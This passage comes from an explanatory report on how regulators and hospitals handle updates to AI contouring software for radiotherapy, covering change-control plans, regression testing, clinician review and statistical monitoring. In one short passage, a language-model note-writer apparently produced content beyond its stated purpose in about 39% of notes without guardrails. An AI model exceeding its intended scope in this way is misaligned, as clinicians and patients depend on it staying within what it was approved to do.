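These rules don't yet apply to contouring software. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, moved that date to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Until August 2028, makers have no explicit EU procedure for getting future changes approved in advance.

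A device already on the market by that date will come under the high-risk rules if its design changes significantly afterwards. Contouring software changes so often that most products would probably come under the rules within a few years. A maker might also rush a major redesign before the deadline, or delay one once the deadline has passed.

The Omnibus keeps AI medical devices in the high-risk group. It also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

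A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* says AI devices would leave the Act's high-risk group unless the Commission later brought them back. EU institutions were still negotiating the proposal in May 2026. If they adopt it in that form, Article 43(4) may never apply to contouring software, and any advance approval of changes would have to come from the revised device rules.

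The same proposal would replace the five-year recertification cycle with open-ended certificates and periodic reviews, a change that MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, supports. The association also wants a clearer distinction between changes that makers can carry out on their own and changes that must involve a notified body.

### NICE's conditional approval

A contouring product passes two checks before routine use in the NHS. It first needs a CE mark or its British equivalent, the UKCA mark. NICE then judges whether the product is worth using.

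In September 2023 NICE allowed nine contouring products into the NHS while their makers collected more evidence, an arrangement it calls an early value assessment. The products came from Siemens, TheraPanacea, Mirada, Carina Medical, Limbus AI, MIM, Philips, MVision and RaySearch. Each also had to pass the NHS's own checks on digital products. Two others, Radformation's AutoContour and Cambridge University Hospitals' open-source OSAIRIS, could not be used until they had a CE or UKCA mark.

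Of the 79 studies in the evidence, 52 were conference abstracts. NICE's external reviewers took data from the 15 they considered most useful, including eight prospective studies. The committee concluded that AI contouring followed by clinician review was probably as good as manual contouring and faster. It noted that AI contours of small structures such as the cochlea and optic chiasm sometimes needed major edits or were unusable. Contours of the same structures also scored poorly in MIM's tests.

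The committee considered the risk low, partly because neither the studies nor its clinical experts had reported any adverse events. That is fairly weak evidence, since the committee also listed adverse events as a gap in the research. Only four of the 11 products had evidence about radiation dose, and the Siemens and MIM products were not among them.

NICE asked the companies for data on:

- how acceptable the contours are and how much editing they need
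- the effect on radiation dose to the tumour and organs at risk
- the time saved, including review and editing
- the staff time and grades involved
- contouring errors and adverse events.

NICE gave the companies three years to collect the evidence and can withdraw its guidance if they fail to confirm each year that the work is on track. An ordinary 510(k) clearance has no such deadline. The NHS study by Inverarity and colleagues supplies some of the data on editing and time, but it did not measure dose.

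NICE also wanted to know how often companies update their software and how updates affect its performance. Its recommendations name products but not versions. Over the next three years, the FDA cleared three new versions of MIM's product. If MIM releases similar updates in Britain, NHS patients could have their organs outlined by networks that none of the 79 studies tested.

Cost is another reason to check the time savings. The products cost £4 to £50 per treatment plan. At £50, the software would need to save a senior radiographer about 47 minutes per plan to pay for itself, but NICE's experts put the usual saving at 10 to 30 minutes.

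### Britain's rules for updates

Device law in Great Britain still rests largely on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. In Great Britain, makers must have significant changes assessed by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. The NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* gives bug removal as an example of a minor change. Its example of a significant change is an update that lets software make a decision that previously needed user input.

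Many updates to a neural network are harder to classify as significant or not. The main guidance on significant changes is old and difficult to apply to AI, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Many manufacturers consult newer EU guidance instead, although the older directive-based guidance still applies in Great Britain. Approved bodies are still working out how the principles apply to AI, so they often decide case by case whether a change is significant.

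Britain plans to introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, according to NSF's *MHRA Reform 2026* (2026). Under the draft, makers could carry out planned software changes without full recertification if a UK approved body had approved the plan, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The provisions exclude class I devices, which have no approved body to review a plan. Contouring software in class IIa or above would qualify.

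Wider changes may follow, because the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on healthcare AI in October 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*).

### Trials in the AI Airlock

The MHRA has been trying out change plans in the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers to see how the rules apply to real products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products chosen from 51 applicants. None of them draws contours, but several raised the same questions about updates.

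PANProfiler is software that looks for signs of cancer in tissue images. In a fairly ordinary update, its maker improved the quality of the data and optimised the model. The new version performed better and kept the same purpose and risk class, but British guidance did not make clear whether the change was significant. Under the FDA's rules, that would depend on how large an improvement the maker intended.

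NHS England tested a plan for managing changes to Safe Summarisation, a tool that uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes. The plan covered changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring system. For each type of change, it set out what would trigger the change, what evidence was needed and who had to approve it.

The tool's monitoring system measures errors such as invented content and missing information. An update that misses a threshold on the same measures is blocked. The maker can therefore directly compare test results with performance in use. MIM's public summary describes no similar link between update testing and monitoring for its contouring software.

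Replacing the language model could count as a minor or major change under the plan, depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family as the old one and whether its reasoning worked differently. The MHRA found more generally that the type of technical change is not enough to decide whether a change is significant.

The maker of DeepX AI, a skin cancer triage tool, explored whether a plan could gradually reduce how often clinicians had to confirm the tool's results. Patients could lose one of their main protections even if the model stayed the same. An equivalent change to contouring software would let some contours go into a treatment plan without review.

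In February 2026, the MHRA presented a draft flowchart for significant changes to a group of regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports strong agreement that the rules should deal with the cumulative effect of small updates, but no agreement on when those updates amount to a new product. Participants also thought that a plan should exclude any change whose effects the maker cannot monitor adequately.

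They regarded an extension from adults to children as probably significant. In the US, Siemens dropped its adults-only restriction through a new 510(k), so the FDA at least had the chance to review the change.

Some products can also go beyond their intended purpose without an update. TORTUS uses a language model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Without active guardrails, about 39% of its notes in real use contained material outside its stated purpose, such as content that could influence a diagnosis. With guardrails, the share was 20%. One guardrail worked well in offline tests but made no significant difference in real use, because it was designed to stop deliberate manipulation and users were not attempting any. The intended use of a contouring network is much easier to enforce, because the network may draw a kidney badly but cannot produce a diagnosis.

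The Airlock is better at finding problems than resolving them. Seven products are too few to show how well change plans work, and the workshop's conclusions are not MHRA policy.

### International principles

Regulators have agreed on the outline of a PCCP, but not on whether to accept one. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that works to align national rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Its five principles are that a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and managed throughout the product's life. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA had already agreed on their own five principles in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*.

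The plan has the same three parts as in the US. Pass marks for the tests should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful.

A changed device should also still meet the performance requirements of the version the regulator previously authorised. Enforcing this for every structure would prevent performance from declining gradually across releases. IMDRF also asks makers to monitor the cumulative effect of their changes. Changing the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation.

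None of this is binding, and some countries do not accept PCCPs. Countries also differ on which changes need review. MIM could release a retrained network to American hospitals under its FDA plan but have to wait for an assessment in Europe, so hospitals in different countries would be using different versions of the same product.

### Canada, Japan and China

According to *Health Canada Machine Learning Medical Device (MLMD) Pre-Market Guidance 2026* (Chen, 2026), Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices provides for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Without such a plan, makers of devices in the two highest of four risk classes need an amended licence for a significant change under the country's Medical Devices Regulations.

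A 2019 amendment to Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act lets a manufacturer have a plan for future changes confirmed in advance. When it makes a planned change, the manufacturer can then notify the authorities instead of applying for a new approval.

China's 2022 guideline on registering AI devices usually requires a new review when a maker changes the algorithm. Retraining on new data needs one if it produces a statistically significant change in measured performance since the last registration. This test is clearer than "could significantly affect safety", but a maker could easily avoid a review by using a small test set, which makes a significant change harder to detect.

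For contouring software, the US, European, British and Canadian systems compare as follows:

| | Who reviews | What is public | Changes that need new review | Can changes be cleared in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA | Summary of each clearance, often with test scores | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and major changes in intended use | Yes, through a PCCP |
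| European Union | Notified body | Product and certificate details, without test results | Substantial or significant changes, depending on the certificate | Under the AI Act from August 2028, unless the device reform changes this |
| Great Britain | Approved body, or notified body for CE-marked products | Registration details, plus NICE's review of products it has assessed | Significant changes | Not yet, but draft regulations would allow it |
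| Canada | Health Canada | Licence details, with decision summaries for some devices | Significant changes in the two highest risk classes; new uses in class II | Yes, through a PCCP |

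## How hospitals test a new version before using it

Clearance lets a maker sell a new version of its contouring software, but the maker's tests can't show how well that version will work on a particular hospital's patients. The hospital's medical physicists, who are responsible for the accuracy of radiotherapy equipment and software, therefore test the product locally before clinical use, which is called commissioning. After an update, they repeat part of this testing by running the new version on old cases to see what has become worse or different, which is called regression testing.

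### Why a cleared product needs local tests

The same product can perform differently in two hospitals because their patients, scans and contouring practices differ, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024). Different products can also perform very differently on the same patients. In *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, Rusanov and colleagues ran six commercial products on 59 patients from their hospital in Perth, Australia. They tested the March 2023 versions of products from Limbus AI, Radformation, MIM, MVision, TheraPanacea and a company that did not want to be named.

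Performance ranged from poor to excellent. On the prostate, the products tested in Perth had median Dice scores of 0.72 to 0.83, all below the 0.85 to 0.91 that another team had found in an earlier study. Rusanov and colleagues attributed such gaps to differences in contouring practices and in how far up and down each team drew an organ. They anonymised the results, and only three of the six products had Australian approval at the time, so the study doesn't show which approved products did badly.

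The hospital later had to switch products when a change in Australian rules made its first one temporarily unavailable. Staff noticed at once that the replacement's contours needed more frequent and more serious corrections. In an informal comparison, the first product scored 8 out of 10 for accuracy and the replacement scored 5.

For commissioning, the Royal College recommends testing the software on at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, ideally including some unusual ones, such as those of patients with metal implants or previous surgery. The hospital should measure geometric accuracy, dose and time, and clinicians should inspect the contours. The team then defines a scope of use, which states the organs, scan types and patient groups for which staff may use the software. The College gives no pass marks because experts have not agreed on any, so hospitals, like makers, have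 to set their own.

The Royal College of Radiologists expects hospitals to evaluate a retrained model before using it, and to do so more thoroughly the larger the change. *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026) is a journal version of this advice. *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation* (Hurkmans, Bibault and colleagues, 2024), written for the European and American professional societies, also covers updates. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for medical physicists (IAEA, 2026) covers the use of an AI system from selection to retirement.

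Radiotherapy departments already tested new versions of other software before using them. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 5.b* treats testing dose calculation software after an update as part of commissioning. In a newer report, the AAPM (2025) advises physicists how to validate "closed" or "black box" systems independently of the vendor.

### How a regression test works

A sound regression test has five steps:

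1. The physicists keep a fixed set of local scans, with experts' contours for each one.
2. They run the old and new versions on every scan, using the same settings.
3. They compare the two versions' contours with each other and flag each organ that has changed by more than a set amount.
4. They compare the flagged organs with the experts' contours, look at the worst cases and check the effect on dose.
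5. For each organ, they accept the new version, restrict its use (for example, by excluding patients with hip implants) or reject it.

Hospitals can save work by first comparing the new version's contours with the old version's, because organs whose contours have not changed need no further testing. This comparison can also reveal changes that would not show up in scores against experts' contours, since two contours can differ from an expert's by the same amount but in different places.

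Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, adopted an early protocol of this kind for EASE, a program it had assembled to measure slow-growing brain tumours on follow-up MR scans. EASE is not used to plan radiotherapy, but updates to it carry a similar risk. If a new version draws tumours slightly larger, a stable tumour may seem to have grown.

*EASE* (van Garderen, van der Voort and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital protocol that uses 20 reference scans. After each update, staff run the new version on all 20 and can release it if the outlines are unchanged. Otherwise, an expert rates the new outlines, and staff can release the update if the ratings are at least as good as before. If the volume of any acceptable outline has changed by more than 25%, the hospital treats the two versions as incompatible. EASE's reports then include a warning to radiologists to process a patient's earlier scans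 again before comparing volumes.

The 25% limit is fairly strict. For a round tumour of 13 cm³, about the median size among the program's first patients, it corresponds to moving the boundary by about 1.1 mm. But at the first release, the neuroradiologist accepted only 13 of the 20 outlines, so the volume check would have used only those scans.

A regression test can prevent harm only if the hospital can refuse or delay the update. Of the six vendors in the Perth study, only one let the hospital apply updates manually. Rusanov and colleagues advise hospitals to check before buying whether they can run two versions side by side and go back to the old one.

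### Changes that release notes may not reveal

Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, tested two updates to Siemens's AI-Rad Companion at a hospital in Tokyo. They ran versions VA30, VA50 and VA60 on scans of 109 patients, with 25 to 29 patients for each of four body regions, and compared the contours of 28 organs.

The team flagged an organ if the average Dice score between two successive versions was below 0.99, the MDA was above 0.5 mm or the Hausdorff distance was above 2 mm. Seven organs were flagged after the first update and four after the second. Both lenses were flagged each time, so the team had to compare the software's contours with those of the hospital's oncologists for nine organs and could leave out the other 19.

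Some of the flags were false alarms. The lens contours, for instance, had grown by only one slice. But with the more usual limits of 0.9, 2 mm and 10 mm, the team would have flagged only the brain and rectum and missed a real change to the bladder. The table shows average scores against the oncologists' contours for four of the nine organs.

| Organ | Update | Dice | MDA | Hausdorff distance | What changed |
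|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | VA30 to VA50 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 1.6 to 1.0 mm | 29.4 to 13.7 mm | Contour no longer included the brainstem |
| Rectum | VA30 to VA50 | 0.85 to 0.85 | 1.5 to 1.4 mm | 7.6 to 11.3 mm | Contour too short in some patients, with a stray piece in one |
| Seminal vesicles | VA30 to VA50 | 0.63 to 0.63 | 2.4 to 2.4 mm | 13.3 to 16.0 mm | Contour reached 1 to 10 slices higher |
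| Bladder | VA50 to VA60 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 1.2 to 0.8 mm | 7.0 to 5.4 mm | Better border with the prostate in most patients |

Comparing the two versions directly revealed a change in the rectum contours that their scores against the oncologists did not show. The Dice score against the oncologists was 0.85 both before and after the update, but the two versions scored only 0.87 against each other. In nine of 25 patients, the new contour was too short, and Siemens did not disclose the decline in its documentation.

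The statistical evidence for that decline is weak. Only the Hausdorff distance changed significantly (p = 0.041), and the team made 33 such comparisons, so one or two could have reached significance by chance. The short contours, which the team could see on the scans, are better evidence.

Even an improvement in the software can require a hospital to change its practice. The new brain contour was closer to the oncologists' own because it left out the brainstem. A hospital that had set a dose limit using the old contour would now apply that limit to a smaller region.

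The MD Anderson Cancer Center, a much larger American hospital, also found changes that the maker's list of updated models did not explain. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports how the hospital tested RayStation, a planning system with built-in contouring, when upgrading it from version 11B to 2024A in June 2025. The researchers reused 75 patients from the hospital's earlier tests and compared both versions' contours with those that doctors had approved for treatment. They also tested the abdominal model for the first time, on 20 more patients.

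RaySearch, the maker, had updated eight existing models, including those for the prostate, the spinal cord and the tops of the thigh bones. The prostate contours improved significantly on one measure. But the contours of the jawbone, right cochlea, right eye, oesophagus and both lungs also changed significantly, though none of these organs was among the eight. Most of the changes were small improvements, such as a rise in the jawbone's Dice score from 0.87 to 0.89, but the left lung's contours became slightly worse.

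Barati and colleagues say the main improvements are consistent with the release notes, but they do not explain why organs outside the maker's list also changed. Version 2024A combined the separate models for different body regions into one, which may be part of the reason. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that even the same model can perform differently after a change in hardware, memory or a software library. A hospital therefore can't safely limit its regression test to those listed organs.

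### Rare failures and the effect on dose

Both studies found gross errors that could easily be missed in an average. In one Tokyo patient, the new Siemens version drew an isolated piece of "rectum" well away from the organ. The largest gap from the oncologists' contour was 57 mm, compared with 12 mm for the old version. In one Houston patient, the new RayStation version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. In another, it marked a shoulder as the right breast.

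A hospital's regression test, like the makers' tests, can easily miss such errors. It is much better at finding a change that affects many patients than one that affects a few. A test with the recommended minimum of 20 cases has a 44% chance of missing a failure that affects one patient in 25. The Houston patients also had mostly typical anatomy, so the test there provided little information about the patients for whom the software is most likely to make errors.

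Barati and colleagues also measured how the contours affected the recorded dose. Using each patient's original treatment plan, they compared the dose inside the software's contour with the dose inside the clinicians'. For the male pelvis, the average difference in maximum dose was no more than 0.3% of the prescribed dose for every organ.

For the oesophagus, the median difference in mean dose was about 1%, but the average difference was 12% and the largest was about 46%. The software had often ended the contour too early, so the calculation left out part of the organ. In one patient, the software's liver contour agreed well with the clinicians', but a small difference at the boundary changed the maximum dose by about 23%.

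The hospital found the new version's performance consistent for the head and neck, chest and male pelvis, and it commissioned the abdominal model. Barati and colleagues advised against using the breast model, which the hospital had already rejected in version 11B. The breast model's average Dice score was 0.66, probably because RaySearch's training data followed different contouring guidelines.

The results come from one hospital, and at least one author is affiliated with RaySearch. But the team reported the failures openly, and its rejection of the breast model makes the study harder to dismiss as promotion.

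### Choosing the reference contours

The Beijing study by Wang and colleagues shows a problem with using contours from past treatments as the reference. The researchers compared three groups of 50 rectal cancer patients. Doctors had contoured the first group by hand, before the hospital introduced its home-built system in May 2018. For the second group, they had edited contours drawn by the system's first network, and for the third, contours drawn by the network that replaced it in December 2024.

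The researchers measured how closely the software's unedited contours matched the ones doctors finally used. They ran the first network on the first group's old scans and got an average Dice score of 0.80 for the organs at risk. The same network scored 0.88 for the second group, even though the groups were similar in age, sex, cancer stage and tumour position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the software influenced the doctors, whose final contours were closer to its suggestions than contours they would have drawn by hand.

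Reference contours that are edited versions of the old software's output could bias a regression test against an update. Contours that experts drew without the software are a fairer reference. A hospital that has used automated contouring for years may have to take these from patients treated before it adopted the software, or ask doctors to draw new ones by hand.

With the new network, the score rose to 0.95 for organs at risk and from 0.88 to 0.93 for the clinical target volume. The failure rate fell for every structure, from 4.33% to 0.33% for the intestine and from 1.67% to 0.67% for the target. But these figures again depend on contours that doctors made by editing the software's output, and the figures for each network come from different patients.

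In a second, fairer comparison from the study, six oncologists working in pairs contoured another 21 patients. For each patient, one pair worked by hand, another edited the old network's contours and the third edited the new network's. The average time was 41 minutes by hand, 22 with the old network and 17 with the new one.

Two senior oncologists then rated the unedited contours without knowing which network had made them. The average rating rose from 3.26 to 4.02 out of 5. The new network did better in 15 patients and equally well in six. This is good evidence for accepting the update, although the researchers did not test its effect on dose. The hospital had trained both networks on its own patients, so hospitals that buy commercial software may not see the same gain.

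### Who does the work

Preparing the reference contours takes much longer than running the software. At the speeds Barati and colleagues report, RayStation would contour all 95 of their patients in about 100 minutes. Contouring 20 patients by hand would take almost 14 hours at the Beijing oncologists' pace of 41 minutes per patient, and a large hospital may need a separate set of reference contours for each of several protocols.

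The hospital does most of this work only once, because it can reuse the test set for later updates. Tomita and colleagues' method saves more time by leaving out organs that have not changed. Someone still has to run the comparison, look at the contours and decide what to accept.

Many hospitals are short of the staff who would test a new version. The UK has 15% fewer clinical oncologists than it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Briefing on AI to support radiotherapy auto-contouring*. The price per plan reported by NICE includes software upgrades and maintenance, but NICE's list of costs does not mention the hospital's own testing.

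The Perth hospital had enough expertise to compare six products, but its clinical staff were too busy to complete the blinded ratings consistently. None of the six vendors offered tools to help with testing. Hospitals that write their own programs to score contours risk introducing further errors. Rusanov and colleagues cite research in which different institutions' results deviated by up to 200%.

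Rusanov and colleagues suggest that hospitals share the work through a central programme that collects cases and validates products. Public hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria have done something similar for RapidPlan, a treatment planning tool. A small clinic could also use test cases from a hospital with similar equipment and patients. Public datasets are a poor substitute because the software's maker may have trained the network on them.

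Sharing would also make the tests better at finding rare failures. If 50 hospitals each tested the same update on 20 patients, most would not see an error that affects one patient in 100. Together they would have 1,000 patients and almost certainly find it.

Each hospital would still need a small test of its own, because a central programme cannot account for every local convention. At MD Anderson, for example, the contour labelled "spinal cord" marks the spinal canal, the larger space around the cord. A network that outlined the cord perfectly would score badly there, and staff who relied on the label could apply a dose limit to the wrong structure.

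## Clinician review and monitoring in use

Two safeguards remain once a hospital has started using a version of the software. A clinician edits and approves every contour before treatment, and the hospital can monitor the software by measuring how much clinicians edit. This monitoring depends on the review because it can only detect errors that a clinician corrected.

### How much of an error clinicians correct

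Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested how well 13 physicians at University Hospital Essen corrected faulty target contours for bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape from day to day, so staff take a new scan at each treatment session and software carries the target over from an earlier scan. The researchers chose 13 short stretches of boundary where two methods of carrying it over differed by more than 5 mm. Each was near a landmark, such as a bone, from which they could work out where the boundary belonged. In separate sessions, the physicians corrected different methods' contours for the same scan without knowing which method had produced them.

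The starting contour still affected the result after the physicians corrected it. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the contour that was further from the right position before correction was also further from it afterwards. The physicians usually changed the worse contour more, but not enough to make up the difference. On average, about 70% of the original error remained. The most thorough physician left 43% of it and the least thorough left all of it. Physicians with at least two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less than newer colleagues.

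Combining all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus contour still left 62% of the error. Extra reviewers can average out one another's mistakes, but they help much less when they all start from the same wrong contour.

Review did improve the expected treatment. With a 3 mm margin around the target, 38% of the regions missed by the worse method would have received too low a dose before correction, and 23% after it. With a 7 mm margin, 8% would still have received too low a dose after correction.

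These cases were deliberately difficult, and the targets came from an image-matching method rather than a network trained to draw them. Physicians would probably correct more of the error on a kidney, whose edge is easier to see. Still, the Beijing study by Wang and colleagues, which covered organs at risk in routine care, also suggested that doctors' final contours stay close to the software's.

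This influence can look like an improvement. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* reports that physicians agreed better with each other, and with their own repeat contours, when they started from AI contours. This agreement is useful if the software has put the boundary in the right place, but otherwise the physicians may all agree on a wrong boundary.

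### How a locked model can decline

Reviewers can be left with more work even if the software never changes. *Performance Deterioration of Deep Learning Models after Clinical Deployment* (Wang, Dohopolski and colleagues, 2022) showed this using data from 1,328 prostate cancer patients at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. The researchers trained a U-Net on patients from 2006 to 2011 and tested it on patients from 2012 to 2022, as if the hospital had installed it in 2012 and never updated it.

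The network did best from 2012 to 2014. After 2015, its prostate and rectum contours agreed less well with the doctors' contours, while its bladder contours held steady. *An Initial Longitudinal Performance Analysis for a Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation* (2022), the team's earlier analysis of 907 patients, indicates the size of the effect. Between the best and worst points of a moving average, the Dice score differed by 0.063 for the prostate, 0.056 for the tops of the thigh bones, 0.032 for the rectum and 0.010 for the bladder. On a sphere the size of a prostate, a fall of 0.063 corresponds to moving the whole boundary by a little under 1 mm. This decline is modest, and part of it is ordinary fluctuation, because the figure compares only the best and worst points.

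In the larger study, the prostate scores depended partly on individual doctors' contouring styles, spacer gels, CT slice thickness, contrast agent, and the use of MR scans to guide contouring. Some of these factors produced images unlike those the network was trained on. Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, began using a spacer gel in 2017 and a version containing iodine, which shows up differently on CT, in 2020. If Dallas adopted spacers around the same time, the network's training data included no images with them.

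Other factors changed the reference contours. A doctor who can see the prostate on an MR scan may draw its edge in a different place, which lowers the network's Dice score even if the network's contours are the same as before. Clinicians have more to correct whether the change is in the reference contours or in the network's output.

Training a model on a hospital's own scans can improve its contours. In *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models*, a model trained on scans from 30 local prostate patients had an average Dice score of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the vendor's model. The vendor's model also did worse than the local one when a patient had a rectal spacer.

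Decline may be slow, or may not happen. Hobbis, Chen and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Performance Assessment of an AI-Based Auto-Segmentation Tool Using Statistical Process Control*, examined a commercial product at Washington University in St. Louis in three months over a year. Its average Dice scores were 0.93, 0.94 and 0.94. But a year may be too short to show a decline, since the Dallas network performed well for about three years. The St. Louis team also scored the software against contours that physicians had edited from its output and approved, whereas the Dallas doctors had never seen the network's contours. If reviewers leave part of each error in place, the St. Louis method will understate any decline.

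### Control charts

Statistical process control is a way for a hospital to monitor software continuously. Factories have long used it to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. Staff plot each measurement in time order, with a target line at the usual average and a control limit on either side. The limits are commonly three standard deviations (σ) from the average:

control limits = average ± 3σ

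If the measurements follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, about one in 370 will fall outside limits of 3σ. Limits of 2σ are more sensitive, but about one measurement in 22 will then set off a false alarm.

A lasting change can be too small to push any single point past a limit, so further rules cover patterns across several points. In the rules that the statistician Lloyd Nelson published in 1984, nine points in a row on one side of the target suggest a shift, and six in a row that steadily rise or fall suggest a drift. In a stable process, any given nine consecutive points have a 1 in 256 chance of all falling on the same side, and any given six have a 1 in 360 chance of steadily rising or falling.

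van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, adapted these rules for Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. From August 2024, the hospital's system saved each contour twice, once as the network drew it and once after an oncologist had approved the plan. A program compared the two using four measures, including Dice and added path length. Poor agreement meant heavy editing.

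| Alarm | What triggers it | Alarms in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | One contour outside the limits on at least three of the four measures | 93 |
| Shift | Nine contours in a row on the same side of the target, allowing a 0.5% tolerance, on any measure | 16 |
| Drift | Six contours in a row rising or falling on any measure | 1 |

Ninety-three of the 3,093 contours (3%) were outliers. Clinicians had edited 88 of these outliers more than usual and five less than usual. Staff investigated all 93 and attributed 12 to human error.

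The most useful alarms came after the hospital upgraded RayStation from version 12A to 2024B, fifteen weeks into the monitoring. Outliers became less common for the heart and more common for the humerus, the upper arm bone. The humerus set off four shift alarms, compared with none under the old version, and its moving average went outside the control limits. Staff had noticed the same decline in their daily work. A regression test might have found it before the upgrade, but the charts showed it in patients the hospital was treating.

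The other 12 shifts were temporary. The drift alarm was triggered by seven successive increases in how much clinicians edited the brainstem contour, which had no lasting effect on the average. Some runs like these will occur by chance when a program checks thousands of contours on four measures.

The charts can also be slow to show a change. Only 67 humerus contours came up in six months, so a run of nine would take about three and a half weeks. The bladder and rectum came up fewer than ten times each, too few for the team to set limits. The team has not tested how many real declines the system would miss.

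They are also much better at detecting an increase in editing than a decrease. Clinicians left about four fifths of the lung contours unedited, so the usual Dice score for a lung was already 1, the highest possible. If staff stopped checking lungs altogether, neither the outlier rule nor the shift rule would raise an alarm.

### What less editing means

*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) found that staff at Imperial College Healthcare, a London hospital group that uses MVision's software, edited the software's contours less over time. The study compared the software's contours with the final ones for 1,255 patients over 18 months. The average surface Dice score (agreement between the two surfaces to within 3 mm) rose from 0.87 to 0.97, and the share of contours that staff left unedited rose from 21.5%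 to 40%.

The software had improved somewhat, which may explain part of the rise in unedited contours. MVision corrected a contour of the heart and pulmonary artery after the hospital reported that it stopped too low. The hospital also set the software to enlarge the spinal cord contour by 1 mm, and changed how it drew the tops of the thigh bones to match the software. Excluding these three organs, the average surface Dice score stayed about the same throughout, but the share of unedited contours still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

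A better model is a less likely explanation for that remaining rise, because a locked network does not improve between updates, and an update that removed large errors should also have raised the surface Dice score.

Staff may instead have learned which errors they could safely ignore. They told the researchers that they had stopped making edits that would not affect the treatment plan, and that their own contouring had become more standardised. The steady surface Dice score supports this account. Edits of less than 3 mm do not affect the score, so staff seem mainly to have stopped making small corrections. If they had begun to accept large errors, the score should have risen, unless large errors had also become more common.

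Staff at other hospitals also concentrate their edits where they matter clinically. Catharina Hospital told staff not to spend much time on changes known to have no clinical impact. In *Large Scale Breast Subset Analysis of Practice Patterns*, Dubrowski, Prashad and colleagues examined 207 breast cancer plans at Stanford University's clinics. Clinicians had modified 53% of the contours used as planning targets and only 8% of the others.

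In the Stanford results, two breast specialists modified 60% of the target contours, while their six colleagues modified 36%. Sensible tolerance does not easily explain this difference, because a target matters just as much whoever reviews it. The specialists may have been more confident about lymph node anatomy, in which case their colleagues were probably accepting contours that a specialist would have changed.

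The most worrying explanation for less editing is automation bias. In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues looked for it at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus by comparing routine editing with editing during commissioning. They followed four radiographers and more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. The radiographers edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine use. On the brain, only one of the four made corrections similar to those at commissioning.

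Less editing in clinical use than at commissioning is weak evidence of bias by itself. Van Acht and colleagues found a similar difference at Catharina Hospital, though it was not statistically significant, and thought the task itself was the more likely cause. Staff at commissioning have to produce what they consider the correct contour, so they probably take more care than a treatment plan requires.

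In the ten days after the Cyprus team showed the radiographers its findings, one radiographer's average surface Dice score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means much heavier editing. A change in the software is an unlikely cause over so short a time. The radiographer had probably been accepting contours that they thought worth correcting once reminded. But ten days may cover few patients, and people may edit too much when they know colleagues are watching. The team did not report whether the extra edits changed the dose.

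Mason and colleagues think the fall in editing in London was probably due to both automation bias and a conscious change of practice. Edits alone cannot distinguish the two, because they measure the errors reviewers corrected rather than the errors the software made. If reviewers stop making corrections, the final contours will match the software's, and a monitor based on edits will show perfect performance.

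A decline in the software and a decline in review can even cancel each other out. Suppose the software's contours are on average 2 mm out and reviewers leave 70% of the error, the average in the Essen study. The software then gets worse, and the reviewers grow more trusting:

| | Software's error | Share left by reviewers | Error in the final contour | Correction recorded by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
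| At first | 2 mm | 70% | 1.4 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Later | 4 mm | 90% | 3.6 mm | 0.4 mm |

The software's error would have doubled and the error in the final contours would have more than doubled, but the monitor would show a third less editing, which looks like an improvement.

### Checks that do not rely on edits

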